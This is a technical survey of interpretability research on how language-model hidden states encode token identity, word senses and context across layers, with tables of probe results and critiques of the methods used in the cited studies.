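A token-identity probe predicts the input token from its hidden state. The researcher trains it on hidden states from one set of documents and measures how often its top prediction is correct on other documents. The documents are kept separate because an ordinary linear probe has enough weights to memorize a small training set. It has one weight for each combination of coordinate and vocabulary entry, or 131 million for Llama-2-7B, with its 4,096 coordinates and 32,000 tokens. The chance level is the accuracy of always guessing the most common token, a few percent in English text. Averaging accuracy over distinct tokens as well as over occurrences shows whether the probe succeeds only on frequent tokens.

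The probe's capacity also affects what a good score means. A large enough network might recover the token by undoing much of the model's computation, as the inversion algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues does for whole prompts. A linear probe that succeeds on new texts shows more specifically that one fixed weighting of the coordinates identifies "bank" in contexts absent from the probe's training data.

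Nearest-neighbour retrieval needs no training. The researcher takes the hidden state of one occurrence, finds the most similar states in a large pool and calculates what fraction belong to the same token. The chance level is that token's share of the pool. The difficulty of the test depends on which other tokens are in the pool, since telling "is" from a comma is much easier than telling it from "was".

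Rogue dimensions can also distort retrieval, and retrieval can fail even when a probe succeeds. In the opening example, if two different tokens have perpendicular token parts and context parts with a cosine of 0.5, their hidden states have a cosine of $(0+9\times0.5)/10=0.45$. Two occurrences of "bank" in unrelated contexts have a cosine of only 0.10. The nearest neighbour of "bank" would then be another word in a similar context, although the probe still identifies "bank" correctly.

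### Token identity is hardest to read in the middle layers

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained token-identity probes on Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. They also tested two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. Their probe applies an affine map (a matrix and an offset) to the hidden state $h$ and compares the result with each token's input embedding $e_v$:

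$$z=Wh+b,\qquad \mathrm{score}(v)=\cos(z,e_v)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row and one column for each coordinate of the hidden state, so its size doesn't depend on the vocabulary. With 4,096 coordinates, it has 17 million weights instead of 131 million. The probe can also predict tokens that never occurred in its training data, because every token has an embedding. Training starts with $W$ equal to the identity matrix, so the probe initially compares hidden states directly with embeddings, and a weak penalty helps keep $W$ close to the identity. The texts were Wikipedia articles cut into 50-token sequences, with typically up to 3,000 sequences used for training.

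The probes identified the token with high accuracy in the earliest layers. Accuracy was lowest in roughly the middle half of the network, partly recovered in later layers, and fell again near the end.

The recovery suggests that the middle layers still held at least part of the information about the token's identity in a form this probe could not read, as the injectivity theorem would also lead one to expect. In a left-to-right model, earlier positions have not received the occurrence's token. They may hold a prediction of it or an earlier copy of the same word, which would help the probe guess, but any other information about the token's identity has to come through the occurrence's own hidden state. A low score from a linear probe gives only a lower limit on what the hidden state contains.

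Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, ran a broader comparison of 25 models in six languages. Their probes predicted a word's lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share, and not the exact token. They conclude that this identity becomes less linearly readable with depth. Their English results for individual models show two different patterns:

| Lexeme accuracy at relative depth | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
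|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

In BERT, GPT-2 and Pythia, accuracy falls at every step through the layers. In Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5, it is lowest halfway through, partly recovers and then falls again, the same pattern Rizwan and colleagues found. Llama 3 shows this pattern only faintly. The two studies used different probes, different targets and mostly different models, so a single choice of method is unlikely to explain why they agree on the newer decoders.

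To control for memorization, Li and Subramani also gave each word form a random label, trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels, and subtracted its accuracy from the accuracy on real lexemes. The difference, called selectivity, was small at all depths. They interpret this as a sign that the high accuracy in early layers comes more from surface correlations than from lexical structure. But a probe can only predict the random label of a new occurrence if it recognizes the word form, so high control accuracy is also evidence that the word can be read off the hidden state. For Gemma 2 2B, subtracting selectivity from real accuracy gives control accuracies of about 0.91, 0.69, 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60 at the five depths, so the dip and recovery appear in the control too.

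Three of their other results bear on why the word remains readable:

- Probes on the output of attention alone identified the lexeme only about 20% to 40% of the time in the middle layers, against 60% to 90% for probes on the hidden state. This fits the picture of a running sum in which the embedding remains a term.
- In OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, lexeme accuracy was higher early in training than at the end, so the decline with depth is at least partly something the models learn.
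- In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, where single activations reach about 8,000, one or two principal components account for most of the variance. A linear probe still identified 61% of lexemes there, which makes this model a real counterpart to the opening example.

### When shared words outweigh meaning

Shared words distort similarity most in the same layers where probes are poor at identifying the token. Rizwan and colleagues tested for this distortion with sets of three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reuses the original's words but changes its meaning. For "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", the paraphrase says that the building contains the parked motorcycle, and the distractor changes "inside" to "outside". A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. A layer whose distances were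 unrelated to words or meaning would pass a third of the time.

They used 125,000 such triplets from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements, and 4,752 image captions from SugarCrepe++. They represented each text by either the average of its hidden states or the last one. With averages, success often dipped in the middle layers and then recovered, while with the last hidden state it levelled off or rose slowly there. Instruction-tuned models matched their base versions up to about the middle layers, then improved faster in later ones. The embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact, where the distractor names a different person or place, but did poorly on captions that differed only in an attribute or a relation.

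Shared words can therefore make the representations of two texts more similar even where a linear probe has trouble identifying those words. This is possible because distance depends on all the variation that the shared words cause, while the probe needs one consistent rule for each token. A few dominant coordinates could also have contributed to the dip, since Rizwan and colleagues scaled the vectors to length one but did not standardize them. Scores on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity also dipped or stalled in these layers, so the models had not simply replaced information about words with information about meaning.

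Token identity in hidden states can affect the automatic scoring of summaries. BERTScore matches each token's hidden state in one text to the most similar hidden state in the other and averages the cosines, so words that appear in both texts can raise the score directly. Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write distractors for 500 news articles that reused each article's vocabulary but conveyed none of its content. The distractor scored at least as high as the real summary in 64% of cases with BERTScore and 20% with BARTScore, which uses the probability that a model assigns to the text. The distractors were designed to cause scoring errors, so these figures don't show how often either metric gets an ordinary summary wrong.

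Model editing, which changes a model's weights to alter a particular fact, showed a smaller effect. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, Rizwan and colleagues tested prompts about facts that should not have changed. The top prediction changed for 56.6% of prompts that shared an edit's wording and 49.3% of those that didn't. An edited answer appeared among the 50 most probable tokens for 8.5% of the prompts with shared wording and 4.3% of the others. The comparison doesn't establish that similar hidden states caused the difference.

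### Retrieval in masked and left-to-right models

The training task affects what happens to token identity in the upper layers. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained six-layer models on the same data for three tasks: translation, predicting the next token, and filling in masked tokens as BERT does. For each of 100 common tokens, they took 1,000 occurrences and added 9,000 occurrences of the ten tokens with the closest embeddings. For "is", these ten included "are", "was" and "were". Picking an occurrence at random would give the right token 10% of the time.

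The share of neighbours with the same token fell steadily with depth in the left-to-right model and fell much less in the translation model. In the masked model, it fell at first and then rose in the top layers. Estimates of mutual information, a measure of how much the hidden state reveals about the token, gave nearly the same curves.

Information about the input token rises in the masked model because the model has to output the token at the current position, which is normally the same as the input token. Voita and colleagues separated the two by looking only at positions where they had replaced the input with a random token. At those positions, information about the input token fell with depth, while information about the correct token rose. The top layers were building a prediction, which usually matches the input, and they can use positions on both sides of the token to do so.

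Later measurements only partly match these curves. Li and Subramani's results for GPT-2 and Pythia show the same steady decline as the left-to-right model, but newer decoders show a recovery. Depth alone can't explain the difference, since GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and shows no recovery. Li and Subramani's BERT results lack the final rise. It may occur in the further transformation that BERT applies after its last layer, before it predicts a token. The change of target from token to lexeme could also matter.

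### Competitors that end in the same token

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, separated the token's contribution from that of its context by holding the token fixed. They recorded the hidden state at the last position of each text after every layer, and compared each intermediate state with the final-layer states of the same text and of other texts. A competitor is another text's final state that is closer to the intermediate state than the text's own final state is. The competitor fraction is the share of the other texts whose final states are competitors.

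For 50 frequent tokens, they collected 40 texts ending in each, all from different documents. Each text thus had 39 possible competitors with the same last token, and they compared these with 39 that ended in other tokens. After the first layer, using cosine distance, the competitor fractions were:

| Model | Same last token | Different last token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.364 | 0.058 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.253 | 0.059 |

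In Qwen2.5 1.5B, about 14 of the 39 same-token texts were competitors, compared with about two of the 39 others, so the token already rules out most alternatives after one layer. But the preceding text already affects the first-layer state too. If that state reflected only the token, a text's own final state would be no closer than those of the other 39 texts ending in that token, and the same-token fraction would average 0.5. In both models, the fraction is lower than that.

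These fractions are only an indirect test of whether the token can be read off its last-layer state. Texts ending in "of" may have similar final states because the model predicts similar next words, even if little information about "of" itself remains. Mudarisov and colleagues also removed each state's component along the embedding of its last token. In all six models they studied, the first-layer state was still closer, on average, to its own final state than to the alternatives. They point out that information about the token could remain in other directions, for example if the early layers had rewritten the embedding.

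### When the word replaces its last token

The results so far average over whole-word tokens and tokens that are only pieces of words, and the two behave differently. Llama-2-7B splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". It is hard to infer the word's meaning from any one of these pieces. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to predict the current token, the next one and each of the three before it. At the last token of a multi-token word or of a name such as "Star Wars", accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers, an effect they call token erasure. Over ordinary held-out text as a whole, accuracy declined only gradually.

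A probe could fail in this way because it saw too few names and split words during training. Feucht and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this for Llama-2-7B. The first and middle tokens of the same names did not show the sharp drop. The typical test sequence also never appeared in the probe's training data, whether or not it was part of a name, so names were at no special disadvantage. Even so, erasure means only that a linear probe can no longer identify the token.

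A representation of the whole word appears to take the token's place. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that such representations form at a word's last token in the early to middle layers. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested this with 8,933 words that are normally a single token in Llama-2-7B. They split each word in two and compared the hidden state at the second piece with that of the intact word, one layer before the last. The match varied even when the second piece was the same token, "or". Its hidden state had a cosine of 0.91 with "poor" when it followed "po", but only 0.48 with "error" when it followed "err".

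This similarity predicted the model's behaviour well. In the fifth of cases with the highest cosines, the split word led to the same top prediction as the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. Busigin and Pinter also trained a linear probe to predict from an early layer whether the reconstruction would succeed. Given one success and one failure, the probe ranked the success higher 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% of the time in natural text. They then swapped parts of the computation between runs and traced the reconstruction mainly to the second layer of Llama-2-7B, where attention brings in a signal from the first piece and the MLP combines it with the second. Across twelve models, the full reconstruction took between one and ten layers.

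Models can rebuild words from single letters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions split into characters. They compared the hidden states with the input embeddings, without training a probe, and counted a token from the unsplit text as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position. At the best layer, they recovered about 96% of the tokens in Gemma 2 9B, 51% to 55% in Qwen2.5 7B and 56% to 71% in Llama 3.2 3B. Accepting a match at any position could inflate these scores, but the main findings held when they checked only the positions of the word's own letters.

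Subtracting the recovered word's direction from the early layers onward made the models answer worse, which suggests that they rely on it. But the peak score predicts performance poorly across model families. Splitting the questions into letters lowered Qwen's accuracy by 2 to 9 percentage points and Llama's by 31 to 36, although Llama eventually recovered more words. Within a family, the models that recovered more words in the early layers generally lost less accuracy.

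A low token-identity score at "astern" may therefore mean that the hidden state now represents "northeastern". Anyone running such a probe should score whole-word tokens separately from the final tokens of split words, and should also test whether the complete word can be read from the hidden states of those final tokens.

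## Finding which words vary most and whether word senses explain it

One possible explanation for why a word's hidden states vary across contexts is that the word has several meanings. A model would then have one vector for "bank" the building and another for "bank" the riverside, and context would mainly select between them. If this is right, words with one meaning should hardly vary, and two occurrences of "bank" with the same meaning should have nearly identical hidden states.

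### Separating the part due to senses

Testing this requires texts in which people have labelled the sense of each word, such as SemCor. The researcher computes three average cosines at one layer: $A$ for pairs of the same word in the same sense, $D$ for pairs of the same word in different senses, and $B$ for random pairs. If two random occurrences of a word share a sense with probability $p$, the word's self-similarity is $S=pA+(1-p)D$. For vectors of length one, the earlier split between token and context then gains a third term:

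$$1-B=\underbrace{(S-B)}_{\text{word}}+\underbrace{(1-p)(A-D)}_{\text{sense}}+\underbrace{(1-A)}_{\text{context within a sense}}$$

The split is exact if $A$ is the same for every sense. The middle term depends on how far apart the senses are and how often the word changes sense, which is not very often in ordinary text. In *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021) drew ten random SemCor sentences for each of several hundred ambiguous words, and the most common sense made up 71% of a word's sentences on average. At least about half of all pairs of uses therefore share a sense. With $A=0.6$, $D=0.4$ and $B=0$, senses would account for about 10% of the variance, and context within a sense for 40%.

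### How much words vary within one sense

Function words provided the first strong evidence against the idea that a word's representation varies because the word has several senses. Ethayarajh found that "the", "of" and "to" were among the least self-similar words in every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo. He concluded that a word's hidden states vary because it appears in varied contexts, not because it has many meanings. "The" is the clearest example, since dictionaries list many uses of "of" and "to". The large number of occurrences of these words does not explain their low self-similarity, because averaging over more pairs makes the average more precise without lowering it.

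Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Lost in Context?*, tested this directly by holding the sense fixed. They took last-layer vectors from seven models for 273,815 sense-labelled words in 83,277 sentences. The models included DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, and SenseBERT, which was also trained to predict broad categories of meaning. They compared vectors for the same word in the same sense, for different words in the same sense (such as "levels", "layers" and "strata"), and for random words. For the models that can fill in blanks, they repeated the comparisons with a mask symbol in place of each word.

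| Model | Same word, same sense | Same, word masked | Synonyms | Synonyms, word masked | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.45 | – | 0.29 | – | 0.17 |
| BERT | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SenseBERT | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| RoBERTa | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| DeBERTa | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| XLNet | 0.93 | – | 0.92 | – | 0.92 |
| GPT-2 | 0.99 | – | 0.98 | – | 0.97 |

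Wang and Zhang read these figures as evidence that a sense keeps a highly consistent representation across contexts. The three-way split gives weaker support for this. In BERT, $1-A$ is 0.33 and $1-B$ is 0.53, so 62% of the variation remains when both the word and its sense are fixed. The same calculation gives 66% for ELMo, 55% for DeBERTa, 49% for SenseBERT and 45% for RoBERTa. Differences between labelled senses cannot explain this remaining variation. The estimates are rough, because an average over all pairs gives a sense with 100 occurrences 110 times the weight of one with 10, and a few dominant coordinates may affect the cosines. For XLNet and GPT-2, the baseline is too close to 1 to calculate a useful percentage from figures with two decimals.

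Masking the word lowered the similarities by only 0.02 to 0.05. Some of the remaining similarity could come from the mask symbol, which all the masked positions share, and Wang and Zhang give no baseline for random masked positions. Comparing same-word similarity with synonym similarity avoids this problem. The gap between them in BERT was 0.05 with the words visible and 0.06 with them masked, and it did not shrink in the other three models either. At the last layer of these models, two uses of "levels" therefore seem to be more alike than "levels" and "strata" mainly because their contexts are more alike. This is plausible for models whose last layer is used to predict the missing word. It also suggests that similar contexts may account for some of the same-word advantage that Ait Hou and Hwa measured in newer models.

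### Why words with many senses vary more even within one sense

In Wang and Zhang's data, words with more senses had lower similarity even between two uses in the same sense, and similarity dropped sharply for words with six or more senses. Garí Soler and Apidianaki found the same effect in a more controlled comparison of 418 one-sense words and 418 ambiguous words, with ten sentences for each word. For the ambiguous words, they used one set of sentences with a single sense, one drawn at random, and one covering as many senses as possible. In every layer of BERT, self-similarity was highest for one-sense words, followed by ambiguous words in a single sense, then the random set, then the set covering the most senses.

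The single-sense and spread-out sets contain the same words, so the gap between them is good evidence that senses matter. But a mixture of senses cannot explain why "room" varies more than "hotel" even when "room" always means a chamber. Garí Soler and Apidianaki conclude that BERT has learned which words are ambiguous, and suggest that it learned this because these words occur in more varied contexts during training.

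Frequency complicates this conclusion, since the one-sense words were much rarer. When Garí Soler and Apidianaki balanced the groups for frequency, and separately for word class, the groups stayed in the same order but the gaps between them narrowed. They also trained classifiers to tell one-sense words from ambiguous ones. Classifiers using BERT's similarities were 79% accurate and those using only word frequency were 77% accurate, a difference of two or three words in a test set of 126. BERT's similarities had a clearer advantage in sorting words into four groups by number of senses, with 49% accuracy against 41% for frequency, where chance is 25%.

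Word class also affects how much a word's representation varies, but the number of senses only partly explains this. Nouns were the most stable class in Wang and Zhang's data, and verbs were the least stable in Garí Soler and Apidianaki's, which fits their average number of senses (1.35 for nouns and 1.83 for verbs). But adverbs had the fewest senses (1.24) and varied about as much as verbs and adjectives. Wang and Zhang suggest this is because the models were trained on too few adverbs.

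A word's usual position in the sentence can also distort a ranking of words by stability. The three most stable words in BERT were "Microscopically", "Petitioner" and "Second", with similarities of at least 0.985, and all three opened their sentences in the examples given. The least stable, "pictorial", "bear" and "neurotic", scored about 0.385 and appeared in various positions. Similarity between pairs of sentence-opening words exceeded the random baseline by 0.42, compared with about 0.20 for words from the 17th position onward. Putting "She said:" in front of each sentence reduced the 0.42 to 0.31, so part of the excess came from position rather than the words themselves. Similarity also fell as sentences got longer, up to a certain length.

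### The signal that senses leave

Word senses can be easy to detect even when they explain little of the variance in a word's representations. In *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, Wiedemann et al. (2019) gave each test word the sense of its nearest neighbour among labelled occurrences of the same word. On two standard tests, this method scored 76.1 and 78.6 out of 100 with BERT and 67.6 and 70.7 with ELMo, compared with 54.8 and 59.0 for always choosing the most common sense. The method works if occurrences with the same sense tend to be slightly closer together than occurrences with different senses, even if most of the distance between them has other causes.

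Those other causes do produce errors. On a test with finer sense distinctions, whose labelled examples came from different kinds of text, BERT scored 59.8, compared with 48.4 for always choosing the most common sense. Wiedemann and colleagues explain that neighbours also reflect similarities in the content and structure of the sentences, so the method needs many examples of each sense. They also plotted six senses of "bank" in two dimensions. BERT's vectors formed some distinct clusters, while ELMo's were only slightly separated. The plotting method, t-SNE, can exaggerate clusters, so the test scores are stronger evidence.

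Discovering senses without any labels has proved much harder. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Marques and colleagues, 2026) found that no fully unsupervised clustering method beat the rule of putting all occurrences of a word in one group, and neither did a language model asked to do the clustering. The rule is hard to beat because one sense usually accounts for most of a word's occurrences. But if hidden states formed one tight cluster per sense, an algorithm should be able to find the clusters.

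Clusters of a word's occurrences need not match its dictionary senses. Haket and Daniels (2024), in *BERT's Conceptual Cartography*, grouped the occurrences of 24 words in recorded British conversations and found five clusters for "duty" and four for "planet". They argue that usage varies more finely than senses do. In "The city is asleep", for example, "city" refers to its inhabitants, a shift that few dictionaries would list as a sense. For "duty", the average similarity was 0.87 within clusters and 0.39 between them. This difference is weaker evidence of distinct clusters than it looks, because the algorithm fitted the clusters to the same data and would also divide data that had no real gaps.

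### Left-to-right models and clues that come too late

Representations in newer decoders also reflect word sense. Ait Hou and Hwa's comparison of same-sense and different-sense pairs is the most direct evidence. Marques and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Liu and others that tested Llama 2 on the Word-in-Context task, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With cosines corrected for anisotropy, the sense signal was strongest around layers 6 to 8 of 32. Scott and colleagues note that the best layer differs between model families, citing Ma and colleagues' results for BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

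*Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) uses people's ratings of how related two uses of a word such as "lamb" are, rather than fixed lists of senses. It measures how well the cosine distance between the word's vectors in the two uses predicts these ratings at each layer. The best layer predicted the ratings considerably better in some models than in others.

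Sense labels cause a particular problem in left-to-right models, because people assign them after reading the whole sentence, while the hidden state at a word depends only on that word and the ones before it. In one of Scott and colleagues' sentence pairs, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", "bank" would get two different labels but have the same hidden state.

Different-sense pairs in which the clue comes only after the word make the sense signal look weaker than it is. Suppose they make up a fraction $q$ of all different-sense pairs. If nothing earlier hints at the meaning, they will be about as similar as same-sense pairs, and the measured gap will be $(1-q)(A-D)$ instead of $A-D$. If half the pairs have late clues, the measured gap is half its true size. One remedy is to have people label each word after reading only the text up to and including it, and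 to drop the cases they cannot decide. Using a later token's hidden state would bring in the clue, but it would no longer measure the word's own hidden state.

Clues that come after the word are probably not the only reason for GPT-2's poor results. Wang and Zhang trained a small network to judge from two vectors whether two words had the same sense. It was right 86% of the time with BERT's vectors but only 60% with GPT-2's. It also reached only 60% with XLNet's, even though XLNet can use text on both sides of a word. Scott and colleagues found that the hidden states of ambiguous words become more alike in late layers while the model's predictions move further apart, so a small gap in those layers does not prove that the model has lost the distinction between senses.

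### Words that carry little information alone vary most

Putting every word into the same template sentences holds the variety of contexts fixed. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with 800 words and 128 sentences in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*. The words came from 16 categories of about 50 each, including famous people, ordinary first names, pronouns, prepositions, and common and rare nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The ten models were BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and eight decoders with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Llama, Qwen3, Granite 4.1 and OLMo 3 models.

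Their hypothesis is that words carrying little information by themselves take in more from their context. To measure how much a word carries, they asked each model about it using 150 multiple-choice questions (the published list runs to 160), such as which age group it denotes or what an object is usually made of. For question $i$ and word $j$, they converted the model's loss on each possible answer into a probability distribution $y_{ij}$. They then compared this distribution with the average over all 800 words, $\bar y_i$:

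$$I_{ij}=\mathrm{JS}(y_{ij},\bar y_i)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(y_{ij}\,\Vert\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\bar y_i\,\Vert\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(y_{ij}+\bar y_i)$$

This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal. For example, if a question has two answers and the average word gives them equal probability, a word that gives them 90% and 10% scores 0.10. A word's information gain is its average score over all the questions.

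Words that were rare or had specific meanings generally had higher information gain. "Newton", for example, had higher information gain than an ordinary first name. Cho and colleagues then computed each word's self-similarity over the 128 templates at every layer. In most models and layers, words with higher information gain were clearly more stable. Names and rare words kept similar hidden states across templates, while the hidden states of pronouns, prepositions and other words with low information gain changed more.

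Every word was measured in the same templates, so the variety of those contexts cannot explain the difference, though the variety of contexts in training still could.

Cho and colleagues checked two features of the design that could have produced the pattern artificially. The first is that some words make the template sentences ungrammatical. Many nouns fit "He smiled and gave a brief ___", for example, but prepositions don't. When the researchers removed the ungrammatical sentences and repeated the analysis in five models, the pattern remained. However, prepositions and nouns then no longer share the same templates, which brings back the differences in context that the design had eliminated. Each version avoids the other's weakness, so the two results together are more convincing than either alone.

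The other concern is that names and rare words often consist of several tokens. In "Mother Teresa", the tokens of "Teresa" always follow "Mother", so part of their context is the same in all 128 sentences, which should make them more stable. Cho and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only two-token words, and the pattern held in the eight decoders. However, this restriction probably changes the makeup of the function-word categories. Most common prepositions are single tokens, so phrases such as "due to" and "next to" would largely replace "of" and "in".

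How much information a word takes in from its context also depends on which words surround it. Cho and colleagues put two words in sequence, such as a man's name followed by "he", and saved the second word's hidden state. They substituted it for the hidden state of the same word standing alone and measured how much the model's answers changed. Men's names changed "he" more than "she", animate nouns changed "who" more than "which", and plural nouns changed "are" more than "is".

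### The proposed mechanism in attention heads

Cho and colleagues look for the cause in the weights of individual attention heads. They use singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of terms that each link one direction to another:

$$W_Q^\top W_K=\sum_i\lambda_i\,q_ik_i^\top,\qquad W_OW_V=\sum_j\omega_j\,o_jv_j^\top$$

The product on the left determines how strongly one position attends to another, and the one on the right determines what it receives. If $h_1$ is the hidden state of the receiving word and $h_2$ that of the source, the attention score (apart from a constant) and the length of the vector that the source supplies are

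$$\sum_i\lambda_i\,(q_i\cdot h_1)(k_i\cdot h_2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\sum_j\omega_j^2\,(v_j\cdot h_2)^2}$$

A source word therefore has a large effect when its hidden state has large components along the $k$ and $v$ directions and the receiving word's components along the $q$ directions match the source's $k$ components. For each head in Llama 3.2-1B, Cho and colleagues added up each word's components along the top three directions of each kind, weighted by their singular values, and correlated the totals with information gain. Words with higher information gain had larger components, especially along the $k$ and $v$ directions. They repeated the analysis on a fifth of the heads in Llama 3-8B.

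They also tested whether a direction affects attention in one head, which linked "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween". Setting the singular value of one pair of directions to zero weakened that link.

This gives a plausible account of why informative words act as sources, but it explains less about why other words change. A larger component along $v$ means that "Newton" can write more into its neighbours, not that "he" receives more than "Newton" does. The correlation could also arise simply because longer hidden states have larger components along most directions. Cho and colleagues do not describe scaling the vectors to equal length or comparing the results with random directions. The decomposition also leaves out the distance between the two words, which affects attention scores in Llama. The test on "pumpkin" shows that a direction affects one head's attention, but not that such directions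 cause the differences in stability among the 800 words.

### What the correlation does not prove

Word frequency is the main alternative to information as an explanation. The prepositions in Cho and colleagues' list occur on average 1,756 times per million words in a large text collection, the pronouns 1,151 times, the famous people 5.4 times and the famous places 0.22 times. Words with little information are therefore mostly very common. "Of" appears before and after almost everything in the training text, so a model may learn to let context determine most of that word's hidden state. The variability and the low information gain could then both result from the same training, without either causing the other.

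Cho and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue against measuring a token's information by its frequency. A token that never occurred in training would have a random embedding and hardly affect the output, yet a frequency-based measure would assign it unlimited information. This shows that the two measures differ in an extreme case, but not which better explains stability among words the model has seen. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how training produces the pattern.

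Cosine similarity also can't distinguish a word that takes in more context from one that starts with a shorter vector. Suppose again that a hidden state is the sum of a token part of length $t$ and an unrelated context part of length $c$ at right angles to it. Self-similarity is then $t^2/(t^2+c^2)$. With $c=1$, a word with $t=3$ has a self-similarity of 0.9 and a word with $t=1$ has 0.5, although both have taken in the same amount of context. This is a real possibility, because a 2023 study by Oyama and others, which Cho and colleagues cite, linked longer word embeddings to higher information gain. Reporting the lengths of the two parts separately would help distinguish the two explanations. Cho and colleagues also used raw cosines, so a dominant coordinate that responds to particular kinds of word could have changed the ranking of the words.

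The information measure also has limits. A word scores higher when its answers differ from those of the average word, and many of the questions suit names and objects better than function words. Asking which continent a word is located on should give a distinctive answer for "Taj Mahal" but not for "of". A language model also generated the word lists, and some words are in the wrong category. The rare verbs, for example, include "quixotic" and "cacophony".

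A stronger test would compare words with similar frequency, number of tokens and embedding length but different information gain. Some existing categories are close enough in frequency to start with. Ordinary first names occur 11.8 times per million words and place words such as "river" and "hill" occur 21.1 times, a much smaller difference than between "of" and "Taj Mahal". If information gain still predicted stability among such words, frequency would be a much less likely explanation.

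## Measuring how much of the context matters

Two natural occurrences of "bank" usually have entirely different text before them, so comparing their hidden states shows that context matters, but not which part of it. A more controlled method is to keep one occurrence and change only the text before it. Researchers have cut that text to its last few tokens, scrambled the distant part, written contexts that give a word a new role, and inserted whole documents.

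### Cutting the context to the last few tokens

The truncation test compares the hidden state of a token in its full text with the hidden state it has after only the last few tokens. Let $h^{(\ell)}$ be the original hidden state after layer $\ell$, $\tilde h_k^{(\ell)}$ the one computed from the last $k$ tokens (including the token itself), and $\mu^{(\ell)}$ the layer's average. The measure is

$$c_k(\ell)=\cos\!\big(h^{(\ell)}-\mu^{(\ell)},\ \tilde h_k^{(\ell)}-\mu^{(\ell)}\big)$$

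A cosine of 1 means that removing the text did not change the direction of the hidden state. The square of the cosine is easier to interpret, because it gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. At a cosine of 0.9, that share is 81%, and the remaining 19% is perpendicular to the other vector.

Cutting the text has two side effects. The first remaining token becomes an attention sink, so the shortened text should start with the beginning-of-text marker. The token also moves to an earlier position, which matters most in models with position vectors, such as GPT-2. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by leaving the full text in place and blocking attention to the part to be removed.

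*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used the truncation test to find out whether early layers specialise in nearby text. The researchers hypothesised that roughly the first 10% to 20% of layers process local text, and that only later layers use text more than ten tokens back. They calculated the median of $c_k$ at each layer on arbitrary passages from the Pile, a large collection of text.

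With five tokens kept, the similarity was much higher in the early layers than in the later ones. It fell gradually from layer 0 to layer 10, roughly levelled off, and rose again at the last layer. It was below 1 even in the early layers, and keeping ten tokens usually didn't bring it close to 1 either. Nanda and colleagues therefore call the specialisation soft.

Keeping only the token itself and the beginning-of-text marker gave much lower similarity than keeping five tokens, even after the first layer, so nearby tokens already have a large effect there. The early similarity therefore doesn't simply reflect the embedding, which dominates the hidden state before the layers have added much.

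The median does not show the long tail of tokens whose representations changed a great deal under truncation. With ten tokens kept, similarity after the first layer was extremely high for ordinary words and word fragments, lower for common words such as "of" and "the", and lower still for punctuation. The model may need to combine a word fragment with its neighbours before it can do much else with it, while a comma's representation may already contain information about a whole clause. Another possible reason is that truncation can turn an ordinary full stop into an attention sink, in which case part of the tail would be a side effect of the test.

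A commenter on the post objected that if early layers handled short distances and later layers longer ones, the curve for ten tokens should fall in later layers than the curve for five, but both fall in the same layers. The reply was that five and ten tokens are both short distances, and the hypothesis concerns text about 100 tokens back. This answers the objection but leaves the hypothesis largely untested, because the published curves stop at ten tokens. A better test would plot the gap $c_{100}-c_{10}$, which should stay near zero in the early layers and grow in later ones if the hypothesis is right.

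The distances over which attention heads operate give some support to the objection. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* reports that six of the twelve heads in that layer spread their attention over about 50 tokens, and two more attend to earlier copies of the current token. *Positional kernels of attention heads* reports that heads in later layers fall into the same basic categories as first-layer heads.

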